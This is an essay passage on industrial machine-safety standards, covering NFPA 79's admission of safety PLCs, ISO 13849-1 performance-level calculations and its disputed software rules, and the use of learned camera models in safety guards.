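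HSE has accepted documented practice as proof in at least some matters. Under its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, which is for inspectors of major chemical sites, a company has made its case if it claims to follow the maintenance clause of IEC 61511 (the process-industry version of the standard) and has documents to support this. Jones's inspectors looked at whether a danger remained, and did not accept following the 1987 guidelines as proof.

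Some researchers have tried to turn expert judgement into numbers. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue that experts should state how confident they are in a claim as well as the claim itself. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a program fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent covers a program that always fails. The overall probability of failure could then be as high as

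0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011,

or about one demand in 90. To support the original figure, the assessor's doubt would have to be well below one in 1,000. It is hard to see how a review of documents could justify that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini were still calling for more rigour in the use of process evidence in a later paper, *Software Reliability and Dependability*.

Jones's advice to assume that software is faulty can avoid part of the problem. If the program needs to work on only 99 demands out of 100, about 300 realistic trials can support the claim that it does. A separate relay circuit that fails once in 1,000 demands can then provide most of the protection. If the two fail independently, both will fail on one demand in 100,000.

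The weak point of this calculation is the assumption that the two channels fail independently. Butler and Finelli found no adequate basis for that assumption when both channels run software, even if separate teams wrote the programs. Independence is more plausible if one channel is a relay circuit, but the two may still share a button, a cable or a maintenance electrician. If a shared cause disables both channels once in 10,000 demands, the probability that both fail is about eleven times the product of their separate probabilities.

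The IEC draft therefore set strict conditions for adding the levels of two systems. The systems had to use different technologies, respond to different physical quantities, and share no parts whose failure might disable both. They also had to be physically separate and follow different maintenance procedures. Otherwise the designer had to analyse the shared causes of failure and show that they were much less likely than the target allowed. A relay and a PLC connected to the same emergency stop button would need such an analysis.

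Field records could in principle show how well the technique tables work, but only if makers reported dangerous software failures in controllers certified to each level, along with the total hours those controllers had run. HSE's study could not provide this comparison because it recorded 34 incidents but no operating hours, and most of the systems in it were older than the standard.

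## NFPA 79 and the US admission of safety PLCs in 2002

IEC 61508 set out how to build safety controllers, but American machine builders could not use one for a category 0 emergency stop until 2002, when a committee of the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) revised NFPA 79.

The 1997 committee had 14 members, including a chairman from the electricians' union, engineers from Ford and General Motors, a state inspector, and representatives of the controller maker Allen-Bradley and two testing laboratories, one of them Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The people who would sell, buy, inspect and test safety controllers all had a say in the rule. NFPA does not test or certify products and has no power to enforce its standards.

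### The 1997 rule and the exception

NFPA (1997) allowed only hardwired electromechanical components in a category 0 emergency stop. The stop could not depend on electronic logic, whether hardware or software, or on commands sent over a network. In a category 1 stop, electromechanical components had to cut the power at the end, but software could control the braking before that.

The 1997 text of NFPA 79 already allowed emergency stops to be either category 0 or category 1, so some American emergency stops could use software before 2002. Automation World mistakenly reported that the 2002 revision was the first to allow category 1.

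In 2002 the NFPA 79 committee kept the sentence requiring hardwired components but added an exception. The exception allowed electronic logic and network links if they met clauses 9.4.3 and 11.3.4 and were listed for category 0 emergency stops. A user of an online forum for PLC programmers copied the new clauses into the thread *lets talk e stops*.

| Subject | 1997 edition | 2002 edition |
|---|---|---|
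| Logic in a category 0 emergency stop | Hardwired electromechanical components only | The same, or listed electronic logic that meets 9.4.3 and 11.3.4 |
| Network in a category 0 emergency stop | Not allowed | Allowed on the same conditions |
| Final removal of power, categories 0 and 1 | Electromechanical | Electromechanical |
| Basis for choosing category 0 or 1 | Requirements of the application | Risk assessment of the machine |

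### The conditions of clause 9.4.3

Clause 9.4.3 covers controllers that use software or firmware (software stored permanently in a device) for safety-related functions. It sets five conditions.

NFPA 79 requires any single failure to lead to a shutdown in a safe state. Read literally, this means the controller must detect every such failure. In that respect the clause is stricter than category 3 of EN 954-1, which lets a machine keep running with an undetected fault as long as the stop still works. But the clause sets no time limit, so a controller that takes an hour to detect a stuck memory bit could arguably comply.

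OSHA's press rule had a similar single-failure condition, which industry blamed for the lack of validators. NFPA's condition applies to the control system, not the brake or the transmission, so an electronics manufacturer could meet it with duplicate channels and self-tests. As Christopher points out, a door switch or a palm button may still need a second channel, because the switch can fail however good the controller is. Automation World's statement that the standards no longer required redundant circuitry was therefore misleading.

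After a failure, the controller must prevent further operation until someone has corrected the fault. A safety relay does this when it detects a welded contactor. A controller that allowed operation again just because someone had switched it off and on would presumably not qualify.

Correcting the failure must not start the machine unexpectedly. If an input card fails during a production run, the press stops. When a technician fits a new card, the guard may be closed and the old run command may still be in memory. The press must stay stopped until somebody deliberately starts it.

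These three conditions deal with broken components. If a program skips the emergency stop block in inching mode, the controller has no broken component to find. Only the last two conditions could cover such a mistake. One requires protection equivalent to that of a hardwired system, and the other requires design to an "approved standard" for such systems.

The clause does not name IEC 61508. A one-sentence note in the annex cites it as providing requirements for control systems of this kind, and the standard's life cycle and technique tables entered American machine safety through that note. NFPA's annexes are not binding, however, and NFPA defines "approved" as acceptable to the authority having jurisdiction. That authority is usually a local inspector, who could in principle accept a different standard.

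### Why a contactor still cut the power

Electromechanical components had to remove the power, whatever logic gave the stop command. Any relays used for a category 0 emergency stop also had to be nonretentive, meaning they drop out when the coil loses current instead of holding their last position.

The clauses give no reason for this, but the German fault lists suggest one. The BIA's testers could rule out some relay faults but always had to assume that a transistor might stay on when it should switch off.

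Pat Mosher, the General Motors engineer, explained to Christopher how a relay backs up an ordinary output card, the part of a PLC that switches its outputs. A wire runs from the output back to one of the controller's inputs, so that when the controller switches the output off, it can check that the voltage has gone. If the voltage is still there, the controller opens a separate relay that feeds the whole card, which cuts power to everything connected to the card. A program, or a person with a voltmeter, must also test each output at set intervals by switching it on and off. Safety-rated output cards do the checking internally, but according to Christopher they still needed the external relay.

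With an electromechanical cut-off, the controller's maker does not have to prove that an output transistor will always switch off. If the contactor cuts the supply to a motor drive (the electronic unit that controls the motor's speed), nobody has to prove anything about the drive's program either.

The maker must show that the controller will detect the button press and release the contactor. The same controller operates both Mosher's relay and the output, so the relay stays closed if the program skips the stop block. Under the 1997 rule, pressing the button for a category 0 stop opened the circuit without relying on a program. Builders who used the exception gave up that protection and relied on evidence about the controller instead.

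Tim Parmer of Siemens, which sells safety PLCs, told Control Design that the new rule could eliminate a lot of wiring "that doesn't enhance safety". His claim goes too far, because a separate relay circuit can still stop the machine when the PLC's program is wrong.

### Equivalent to which relay circuit?

Clause 9.4.3 does not specify which hardwired system a controller has to match. By Hauke and colleagues' figures, a controller with 0.5 dangerous failures per million hours would have about half the dangerous failure rate of a circuit with one contactor, but nearly six times that of a circuit with a safety relay and two monitored contactors.

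A failure rate would also have settled only part of the question, since it leaves out mistakes in the program.

Christopher published a table matching category 2 of EN 954-1 to SIL 1, category 3 to SIL 2 and category 4 to SIL 3. An engineer replacing a category 4 relay circuit could therefore look for a SIL 3 controller. But Christopher called the correlation loose, and it was a magazine's rule of thumb, not part of NFPA 79. Frank Watkins, who managed safety controllers at Rockwell Automation, conceded to Control Design that the standard lacked the details users needed to decide what level of safety to apply. He wanted the next revision to be more quantitative.

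Several parties judged whether the protection was equivalent. A testing laboratory examined the controller. The machine builder chose it, wrote the program and tested the machine. The local authority then had to approve the installation because, according to a 2018 Siemens white paper, electrical equipment in the United States may not go into operation without such approval. An inspector can check the laboratory's listing in a few minutes but can hardly check a safety program. In practice, equivalent protection probably meant that the controller had the right listing and that the builder said the design followed IEC 61508.

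### Listing as evidence

Clause 11.3.4 required controllers used in safety-related functions to be listed for that use. OSHA's press rule also required an outside check, but the examiner had much less to do under clause 11.3.4. Laboratories such as UL already listed electrical products, and they could examine one controller without taking responsibility for the press, the brake and the installation. The maker could spread the cost over every controller it sold. These differences probably explain why laboratories took on this work but not the checks required by OSHA's rule.

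A listing is also weaker evidence than the yearly check of the whole installation that OSHA wanted. It covers the controller and its built-in software, but not the machine builder's program or the wiring to the button.

The system had gaps at first. In October 2003, Control Design reported that manufacturers' modules were listed but not labelled, so an installer could not confirm the listing from the product. Dave Shaeffer of Pearson Packaging, a machine builder, said that some of the components needed for a complete control panel had no UL listing. Some customers were waiting to see how the matter would be resolved.

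### Slow adoption after 2002

A year after the change, Control Design found no upsurge in the use of programmable safety systems. American customers still tended to specify hardwired safety controls, and builders supplied what customers ordered. Shaeffer said Pearson's specifications had not changed and would not until customers asked. Roger Bates of DW Fritz, an Oregon builder of custom machines, said much of the company's work followed IEC standards because many of its customers were European.

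Tammy Forman, a safety engineer at the car maker DaimlerChrysler, said that few American builders were using programmable safety under NFPA 79. She said this was because the standard was less prescriptive than the IEC's and so took care to conform to. The magazine reported, without giving details, that DaimlerChrysler had succeeded with a comprehensive programme that few other users could match. If so, a large company with its own safety engineers could produce the evidence required in 2002, but a small one would have found it difficult.

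Vendors explained the American lag differently. According to Control Design's *There's safety in machines* (2007), Thomas Pilz, who ran the North American business of the safety-control maker Pilz, had blamed it mainly on the restrictions in NFPA 79. His company stood to gain sales from their removal. Adoption was slow at first after 2002, which suggests that the restrictions were only one of the obstacles.

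Some builders welcomed the change. Bill Elrod of Hartness International wrote in 2004 that his company had worried that American code committees might not approve networks that carried both safety and ordinary control signals. Joe Quigg of International Automation, an Ontario company, told Christopher in 2006 that a safety PLC was the only real option for its latest production line. The PLC saved engineering time, material and space, and a hardwired system could not have provided the same functions.

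Christopher wrote that adoption was accelerating "at an unprecedented pace", but a year later the same magazine described progress as still too slow. Neither article gives sales figures or the share of new machines with programmable safety, so the pace of adoption is uncertain.

The effect on injuries is also unclear. The 2007 article reports that Johnson & Johnson had 23 amputations worldwide in 1982 and none in the 14 months to September 2006. It attributes the decline to a safety strategy based on standards, but does not say how many of the company's machines used software for safety.

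### Who could change the program

Forman warned that passwords alone would not make a programmable safety system secure. Tomack stayed with relays because of the risk of unauthorised changes, a common worry even though NFPA 79 already addressed it. The 1997 edition limited program changes to authorised staff, who had to use an access code, a key switch or something similar, and it let a manufacturer lock the program entirely for safety reasons.

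Christopher thought that PLCs had lacked good enough control over revisions and levels of authorisation for safety work. The complaint is fair, but anyone with access to a relay cabinet can also bypass a guard switch with a short piece of wire. A bypassed safety system was the most common recorded cause of the press injuries OSHA reviewed. The next electrician who opens the cabinet can at least see the wire, whereas a changed line of program shows up only if somebody compares the program with an approved copy.

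### Drives that replace the contactor

NFPA relaxed the requirement for electromechanical power removal four years after it admitted safety PLCs. Allen-Bradley (2011), which sells drives and safety PLCs, dates the change to September 2006. A new exception allowed safety PLCs, drives and other programmable devices to be the final switching element if they were designed to the relevant safety standards. The IEC's wiring standard contained the same change. Allen-Bradley promised significant savings in equipment, wiring and cabinet space but gave no figures.

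The usual method is called safe torque off. A drive turns a motor by switching its power transistors on and off in a rapid pattern. Control Design's *Electronic Drive Requirements* explains that safe torque off reliably disconnects the signals that carry this pattern, so the motor can no longer produce torque. In Allen-Bradley's version, an optional safety board sits in series with the signals, and the drive has a separate enable input.

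This answers much of the old objection to transistors. A single transistor that fails by conducting cannot keep an ordinary induction motor turning, because rotation requires several transistors to switch in sequence. But the motor may coast, and a raised load may drop, so some machines also need a brake. The drive can also remain live, so an electrician must still isolate it before working on it.

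Once the contactor was gone, the drive's maker had to prove that the electronics would stop driving the motor even after a fault. In Automation World's *Driving Functional Safety in Motor Drives* (2010), Kevin Connelly of UL said that standards now made it possible to build safety functions into the drive and certify them. UL sells such certification, so Connelly had an interest in promoting it.

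A later exception allows the motor to stay under power after an emergency stop if cutting the power would create additional risks. The machine may then make a controlled stop and hold its position, but the control system must monitor the standstill and safely remove the power if the machine moves. This is close to a category 2 stop, which the emergency stop rule otherwise excludes. The exception may date from the 2018 edition, since the BNI Books catalogue entry *NFPA 79 Electrical Standard for Industrial Machinery 2018 Edition* lists alignment with the IEC standard and changes to the emergency stop conditions.

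### The button, the network and the next edition

The committee has been stricter about the emergency stop button. In December 2021 Robert Gruendel of Amazon proposed allowing electronic emergency stop devices. The committee refused, saying that such devices would not meet the requirements for direct (positive) opening and latching (NFPA, 2022). Gruendel was proposing an alternative to those requirements, so this reason only restated the rule. A better argument would have been that a mechanical button needs no electronics to open its contacts. The button must still be mechanical, although the rules now let electronics handle the logic and the final switching.

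Gruendel also wanted to let emergency stops generally leave the power on unless the machine moved. The committee replied that the existing text was adequate, so the powered standstill remained an exception. He also proposed requiring devices to be listed for their specific safety application, but accepting a manufacturer's written confirmation if its documents did not mention that use. The committee rejected this as unsupported and warned of unintended consequences.

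Over a network, an attacker could reach a safety program from outside the plant, a risk the 2002 conditions had not mentioned. For the 2024 edition, NFPA (2023) added a clause on cybersecurity. Under it, connected machinery "shall be permitted" to have an assessment of its weaknesses, a certificate that its design resists attack, and documents recording both. Builders could already do all this, and the clause does not require it. Its annex suggests suitable standards and accepts certification by either the manufacturer or a testing laboratory. The 2002 rule, by contrast, required safety controllers to be listed.

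The 2024 edition also requires surge protection for machines with safety circuits, unless the builder has dealt with the risk of overvoltage in another way. Intertek (2023), a testing company, applies the edition to its certifications from January 2026. Products it has already certified can keep their certificates without meeting the 2024 edition, unless a later modification requires a new evaluation.

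In March 2025 the committee prepared the first draft of the next edition. The changes published by NFPA (2025) reword the ban on flat switches and on-screen buttons as emergency stops, but otherwise leave the emergency stop rules and clause 9.4.3 unchanged. The draft also adds wheeled, tracked and legged robots to the examples of industrial machinery. A legged robot may fall over when it loses power, so its builder may well need the exception for a powered standstill.

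## ISO 13849-1 and the British vote against it

NFPA 79 allowed American builders to use a listed safety PLC but gave little guidance on how to design one into a machine. Three standards gave European builders both permission and a design method in 2005 and 2006: IEC 62061, ISO 13849-1 and a new edition of the wiring standard IEC 60204-1.

The fifth edition of IEC 60204-1, published in October 2005, replaced the 1997 edition and seems to have lifted that edition's apparent ban on electronic logic in category 0 emergency stops. Allen-Bradley says the IEC standard made the same change as NFPA 79. The list of national differences in the standard's foreword has no entry on emergency stops, so no country recorded a wish to keep the old rule. Later practice also suggests that the ban ended. Hauke and colleagues describe safe torque off, in which a drive's electronics stop the motor, as a way to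 carry out an emergency stop, and they class it as a category 0 stop under the wiring standard. IEC (2016) has since issued a sixth edition, which also covers programmable equipment.

Once software was allowed, builders needed a way to show that a particular circuit was good enough. IEC 62061, published in 2005, adapts IEC 61508 to machinery and keeps that standard's safety integrity levels, except for SIL 4, which no known machine needs. It covers only electrical and electronic systems, and anyone developing a new programmable controller must still use IEC 61508. ISO 13849-1 also covers hydraulics and pneumatics, is about 100 pages long and keeps the control categories that machine builders already knew from EN 954-1. Of 715 people surveyed by ISO and IEC in 2012 and 2013, 90 per cent used ISO 13849-1.

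### How a designer finds a performance level

The second edition of ISO 13849-1, dated November 2006, assigns each safety function a performance level (PL) from a to e. The designer works out which level the machine needs, then checks whether the circuit reaches it.

The required performance level (PL) depends on how serious the injury could be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Protecting an operator who reaches under a guillotine blade all day and cannot pull back in time requires PL e. A risk of serious injury requires PL c if exposure is rare and escape is possible. These criteria do not strictly apply to an emergency stop, which is a backup for other safeguards. Hauke and colleagues argue that the standard's requirements still apply to it, because it has to work when those safeguards have failed. In their example with a safety relay,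 the emergency stop needs PL d, while the one on their paper guillotine meets PL e.

Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failure rates:

| PL | Dangerous failures per million hours | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10 to 100 | None |
| b | 3 to 10 | 1 |
| c | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| d | 0.1 to 1 | 2 |
| e | Below 0.1 | 3 |

The performance level (PL) that a circuit reaches depends on its control category, the reliability of its parts, its self-tests and its protection against failures that affect both channels at once. A circuit can reach at most PL b in category B, PL c in category 1 and PL d in category 2, and only categories 3 and 4 allow PL e.

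To assess a channel's reliability, the designer adds up the failure rates of its parts and converts the total into a mean time to dangerous failure. This must be at least three years. Times above 100 years count as 100, so that designers can't make up for a weak layout with excellent parts. Since 2015, the cap for category 4 has been 2,500 years.

The standard expresses the effect of self-tests as diagnostic coverage. A table assigns common tests a value of 0, 60, 90 or 99 per cent. The designer then averages these values over the circuit, giving more weight to the parts that fail more often.

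Hauke and colleagues work through an emergency stop for a motor drive in which an ordinary PLC tells the drive to brake. In a separate channel, a relay drops out after a short delay and cuts the drive's torque. The PLC has a mean time to dangerous failure of 50 years, and the drive's braking function has 100 years. Together they give their channel

1 ÷ (1/50 + 1/100) ≈ 33 years.

The relay channel comes out above 100 years and counts as 100. The standard's formula for averaging two channels then gives

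⅔ × [33 + 100 − 1 ÷ (1/33 + 1/100)] ≈ 72 years.

Tests detect about 60 per cent of the dangerous failures in the PLC and the drive and 99 per cent of those in the delay relay, for a weighted average of 65 per cent. With a small allowance for the drive's torque cut-off, the category 3 circuit has 0.17 dangerous failures per million hours and reaches PL d, the second-highest level. An ordinary PLC forms half of this circuit, although under EN 954-1 one working alone could not get beyond category B.

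A chart in the standard saves designers the mathematics behind the last step. Results from the handbook show how the properties trade off against each other:

| Circuit | Category | Mean time per channel | Diagnostic coverage | Dangerous failures per million hours | PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button and one contactor | 1 | 100 years (capped) | None | 1.1 | c |
| Air valve tested by an ordinary PLC | 2 | 72 years | 60% | 0.76 | d |
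| Sensors that let pallets pass a light barrier | 3 | 35 years | 63% | 0.52 | d |
| Two monitored contactors | 3 | 100 years (capped) | 90% | 0.043 | e |
| Two-hand control of a paper guillotine | 4 | 31 years | 98.6% | 0.097 | e |

The guillotine's channels are less reliable than the pallet sensors' channels, but its failure rate is about a fifth of theirs because its tests detect nearly every fault.

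A design in category 2, 3 or 4 must score at least 65 out of 100 points for measures against common cause failures. Separating the channels earns 15 points, protection against overvoltage 15, and protection against environmental conditions 35, which adds up to 65. Building the two channels differently would earn another 20, but a designer who already has 65 doesn't need them. Two identical controllers with the same program can therefore pass, and the standard relies on its software rules to address any mistake they share.

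### One emergency stop, calculated twice

In the handbook's example of an emergency stop with a safety relay, the relay reads the button through two contacts and switches two contactors. People press the button twelve times a year and start the machine 24 times, so each contactor switches 36 times. A tenth of these contactors fail dangerously within two million cycles, which gives a mean time to dangerous failure of

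2,000,000 ÷ (0.1 × 36) ≈ 556,000 years.

The handbook gives 55,556 years, apparently by mistake, but the error doesn't affect the result because the standard counts either figure as 100 years. With 90 per cent diagnostic coverage in category 3, the pair of contactors contributes 0.043 dangerous failures per million hours. The button contributes the same, and the relay's manufacturer gives 0.0023 for the relay.

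Suppose a safety PLC now takes the relay's place. Hauke and colleagues estimate 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours for a safety PLC suitable for PL d, which they use in a circuit that limits a motor's speed. Put into the emergency stop, this figure changes the sum as follows:

| Part | With safety relay | Share | With safety PLC | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop button | 0.043 | 49% | 0.043 | 18% |
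| Safety relay or safety PLC | 0.0023 | 3% | 0.15 | 64% |
| Two contactors | 0.043 | 49% | 0.043 | 18% |
| Total per million hours | 0.088 | | 0.236 | |
| Performance level | e | | d | |

The button and the contactors account for nearly all of the calculated risk in the circuit with the relay, while the controller accounts for almost two thirds of it in the circuit with this PLC. The comparison is unfair to safety PLCs in general, because this relay is suitable for PL e and this PLC only for PL d. A controller with fewer than about 0.014 dangerous failures per million hours would keep the whole circuit in PL e.

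The contactors' large share comes mostly from the rules, under which frequent testing can matter far more than wear. In a guard door circuit, the handbook uses contactors of the same durability that switch 5,840 times a year. They wear about 160 times as fast as those in the emergency stop, but their calculated failure rate is only 0.0023, about a nineteenth as high. That circuit is in category 4, where the cap is higher, and its checks count as 99 per cent effective.

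On a large machine, the total also depends on what the designer includes. Hauke and colleagues describe a machine with 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives. It is impossible to predict which button will be pressed or where the person in danger will be standing, but no one can be within reach of all 50 drives. Under the handbook's method, the designer therefore assesses the worst place on the machine, where three drives might be dangerous. Each drive's torque cut-off contributes 0.015 dangerous failures per million hours, so three drives, the button and the safety relay total 0.09, just inside PL e. Counting all 50 drives would give 0.8, which is PL d. The local count is a fair measure of the risk to one person, but a designer who overlooks a fourth drive will give the machine a higher level than is justified.

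As with the hardware figures of IEC 61508, a mistake in the machine builder's program changes neither total. Software can only limit the result, because a safety function cannot have a higher level than its lowest-rated part, however small the sum. If the builder develops the stop program by the rules for PL d, the whole function gets PL d at most, even if the hardware is good enough for PL e.

### The software rules

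EN 954-1 had no requirements for developing software. ISO 13849-1 introduced them in 2006, in a clause of about five pages. The clause distinguishes embedded software, which the controller's manufacturer writes and installs, from application software, which the machine builder writes for a particular machine.

Both kinds follow a simplified version of the V-model, a common plan for software projects that pairs each design step with a later check. For the stop function on a press, the work would go roughly like this:

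1. The builder writes a specification that lists what must stop, in which operating modes, how quickly, and at which performance level. Somebody who did not write it reviews it.
2. The programmer divides the task into modules and decides which ready-made functions to use.
3. The programmer designs and writes any new modules.
4. Tests of each new module check it against its design.
5. Integration tests check the complete program, running on the real controller, against the system design.
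6. Validation checks the behaviour of the finished stop function against the specification, without looking inside the program.

Under the standard, application programmers are expected to use a language of limited variability, typically a graphical one in which they connect ready-made functions. Even these languages contain constructs that easily lead to mistakes, so Hauke and colleagues advise programmers to use only part of each language, and the programming tool often enforces the limit. A builder who writes the stop program in a general-purpose language such as C must follow the stricter rules for embedded software.

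Ready-made function blocks reduce the work further, because the builder need not retest the inside of a block that is already certified. The builder must still validate the combination of blocks as a new function, since the program may call a block incorrectly or not at all.

Many builders write the safety program and the ordinary program with the same tool. The ordinary program must then never overwrite a safety signal, and the programmer must not combine an ordinary signal and a safety signal with a logical OR. If either program could run a motor on its own, the ordinary program could keep it running after somebody had pressed the emergency stop.

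The demands rise with the performance level. For PL c, the programmer may write the specification if a colleague reviews it. For PL e, Hauke and colleagues suggest that the software project manager write it and that somebody more independent, such as the head of hardware engineering, join the review. At the lower levels, someone need only read through the code. At PL d and e, the builder should also trace how data and control pass through the program, and must run extended functional tests, which include unusual and faulty inputs. One of the handbook's questions for this analysis is which functions run only under certain conditions. A careful answer would reveal the jump that skips the emergency stop block in inching mode.

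If one program contains several safety functions, the rules for the highest required level usually apply to all of them. After a change, the builder returns to the step where the change was made and repeats everything that follows. The records must show who did each task, which tools they used and which version runs on which machine.

### Why a short stop program gets lighter treatment

The requirements for embedded and application software differ most at PL e. Embedded software at this level must meet the SIL 3 requirements of IEC 61508, although the rules for PL d are enough if the two channels run programs that differ in specification, design and code. Application software written in a limited variability language only has to meet the requirements in the five pages on software in ISO 13849-1, even at PL e.

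Size is one reason. Hauke and colleagues cite estimates of about 25 mistakes per 1,000 lines in ordinary software and two or three in well-written software. At 2.5 per 1,000, there would be one mistake for every two stop programs of 200 lines, and 250 mistakes in 100,000 lines of built-in software. These are crude averages, and most mistakes are harmless. A short program is also easier to check, since a reviewer can read 200 lines in an afternoon.

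The built-in software also runs the memory tests and comparisons behind the controller's diagnostic coverage, so a mistake in it can undermine the hardware calculation as well, and affects every machine that uses the controller. The builder's program runs on this tested software and is written in a language that leaves less room for error. There is also a practical argument, since a firm with two programmers could hardly carry out the full IEC 61508 procedure for every machine it sells.

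However, most serious mistakes may come from the builder's side. Of HSE's 34 incidents, 22 had their primary cause in the specification or in changes after commissioning. Hauke and colleagues also say that safety-critical faults tend to enter during specification, design and modification, and they regret that application programmers often give these phases less attention. Builders frequently rework a program so heavily while commissioning a machine that the original specification no longer fits the program. The rules call for the right work, above all a reviewed specification and repeated checks after changes, but it is much less certain that a small firm under pressure to deliver does that work.

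### The British objection

CEN, the European standards body, approved ISO 13849-1 in October 2006. Britain had voted against it but, as a CEN member, had to publish it. It did so on 31 May 2007 and explained its vote in a national foreword, warning that designers might produce complex electronic and programmable systems with "inappropriate safety performance for their intended application". In a footnote, it extended the concern to software developed separately for use in such systems.

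The British committee recommended ISO 13849-1 mainly for safety systems of low complexity. For complex ones it recommended EN 62061, the European edition of IEC 62061, until ISO and IEC had published a joint report on how the two standards fitted together.

The foreword cites no accident and doesn't explain how the poor performance would arise. The most likely worry is that the calculation would look more complete than it was. A designer could add up manufacturers' figures, arrive at PL e and treat five pages of software rules as a formality. National habits may also have played a part. British practice since the 1987 guidelines had centred on managing a system through its whole life, whereas ISO 13849-1 grew out of the categories. The German standards institute also held the secretariat of the European committee that prepared the standard.

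Hauke and colleagues belong to the institute whose experts helped write the standard, and their handbook in effect replies to the British committee. They say that the rules for embedded software are based on the essential requirements of IEC 61508, and that the simplified calculations err on the safe side. They also cite a joint report by members of both standards committees, which ISO and IEC published in 2010. It concluded that the two methods differ but can achieve a comparable reduction in risk, and it warned that only people with experience should combine them. The British committee had meant its advice to prefer EN 62061 for complex systems to last only until this report appeared.

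The reply is convincing for the controllers. IEC 62061 refers developers of new programmable controllers to IEC 61508, and ISO 13849-1 does much the same at PL e, so the choice between the two matters less than the foreword suggests. The reply is weaker for the machine builder's program, because the handbook contains no measurements showing that programs written under the short rules are as safe as those written under longer ones. The two committees that made the judgement of "comparable" also had an interest in both standards surviving.

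The committees later tried to replace the two standards with one. Work began in 2012 and fell at least two years behind schedule amid heated argument. ISO's committee abandoned the project in October 2015, and the next edition of each standard was published separately.

### The slow end of EN 954-1

EN 954-1 was due to be withdrawn by November 2009, after three years in which builders could use either it or ISO 13849-1. The European Commission then extended its use until the end of 2011. A builder who stayed with the old standard could name a category without calculating a failure rate or following any rules for software. If the British committee was right to worry about programmable systems, the extension cannot have helped, because EN 954-1 covered them even less than ISO 13849-1 did.

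### The editions of 2015 and 2023

By 2015 one software rule had proved impossible to apply. The 2006 edition extended its requirements for embedded software to every programmable device in a safety function, including ordinary PLCs and drives. Makers of ordinary PLCs did not usually confirm that they had followed them, and a machine builder could not check afterwards. Hauke and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had demonstrated compliance for such devices. Designers used them anyway, and an annex of the standard contains an example with an ordinary PLC and an ordinary drive. This comes close to what the British committee had feared, since a circuit could be rated PL d without anyone checking that it met one of the standard's own conditions.

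The third edition, in 2015, dropped the demand for proof in certain cases. A builder may use ordinary devices up to PL b without evidence about their embedded software. To use them without this evidence at PL c or d, the circuit must also have two channels of different technology, such as a PLC in one and relays in the other. The exemption does not cover PL e. Two PLCs of different brands do not automatically count as different, because they may contain the same software or even the same hardware. The new rule replaced evidence that builders could not obtain with a feature that an inspector can see in a circuit diagram. It also requires the channels to differ in these cases, rather than only awarding an optional 20 points for the difference.

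Another change lets the designer reduce a machine's required level by one step if a dangerous event is unlikely, for instance because similar machines have had few and minor accidents. Hauke and colleagues add that the result must not fall below the level of the machines used for comparison. Those machines may have few accidents because their safeguards are good.

The 2015 edition also limited a weakness in category 2 that Kleinbreuer and colleagues had objected to in the 1990s. If a test finds a fault and the control system cannot bring about a safe state, a warning to the operator is now enough only where the required level is PL c or lower.

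The new edition accepted hydraulic, pneumatic and mechanical parts without failure data if they were "proven in use". The user's records must show that dangerous systematic faults are sufficiently unlikely in the particular application. Hauke and colleagues found it unclear why the definition leaves out random failures, and noted that machine builders had not commonly produced such proof before.

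Work on the next revision began in 2016, partly to overhaul the software rules. The fourth edition, published in 2023, brought validation requirements from the standard's second part into the first and added an annex on avoiding mistakes in software design.

### Whether the fear came true

No accident study or field record appears to test the British prediction. A test would have to compare how often application programs caused failures in machines built to ISO 13849-1 and in machines built to IEC 62061. That would require knowing how many machines of each kind were running, and accident reports would have to state which standard the builder had followed.

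The closest the handbook comes to field evidence is its discussion of paper guillotines with programmable controls. Hauke and colleagues report that accidents on comparable machines are few and not severe, but they give no figures. Even if they are right, the guillotine in their example is a favourable case, because it has a microcontroller in one channel and a purpose-built logic chip in the other, and its designers worked to PL e. Its accident record would be a poor guide to the safety of a packaging machine with a short stop program that one person wrote and a colleague reviewed.

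A low number of reported failures on such machines would also be hard to interpret. If the button is pressed twelve times a year, nearly always during normal production, a program's failure to respond to it in inching mode could go unnoticed for the life of the machine.

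## Machine learning in machine safety functions

The "virtual guard" that Gaskill considered in 1994 is now on sale. A camera films the floor around the machine, a learned model classifies what is in the picture, and the machine stops if the result is "person". Developers collect pictures, label the people in them, and run a training program that adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its results mostly match the labels, so nobody writes the rules that the model applies.

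A light barrier stops a machine whether a hand or a pallet crosses it, so designers have to add more sensors to let pallets through. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* describes a prototype from two German research institutes that avoids this by using a camera system that distinguishes people from other things. The system is intended for people working beside robots. Gaskill's objection that such a sensor may be as hard to assess as the machine it guards still applies.

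### Where the learned part ends

A camera system of this kind might work as follows:

1. The camera delivers a picture, perhaps 30 times a second.
2. The model gives each region of the picture a score for "person".
3. An ordinary program compares the scores with a threshold and checks whether the person is inside the danger zone.
4. If so, the program switches off its output to a safety relay or safety PLC.
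5. Two contactors open and cut the power.

Only step 2 uses a learned model. Designers can assess the other steps with the methods of ISO 13849-1. According to Hauke and colleagues' figures, the safety relay and two monitored contactors add only about 0.045 dangerous failures per million hours. But those parts act only when a stop signal reaches them. If the model gives a low score to a worker kneeling behind a crate, the contactors stay closed even though no part has failed.

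It also matters whether losing the signal stops the machine or lets it run. In a hardwired stop circuit, a broken wire stops the machine. A camera with a covered lens produces a picture with no person in it, and a carelessly designed system would then let the machine run. To prevent this, the designer could require the program to find fixed marks on the floor in every picture and stop the machine when it cannot. The system could also feed the model a stored picture of a person every few seconds, much as a light barrier tests its own beam. This test would reveal a hung processor, but not a posture the model fails to recognise.

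### The entry on artificial intelligence in IEC 61508

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3, the software part of the standard, covers the subject in one line, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", in row 5 of its software architecture table (Table A.2). The table makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at every higher level, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices. *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text by Lundteigen, explains that "not recommended" is strong advice against a technique, and that anyone who uses the technique anyway should justify the choice.

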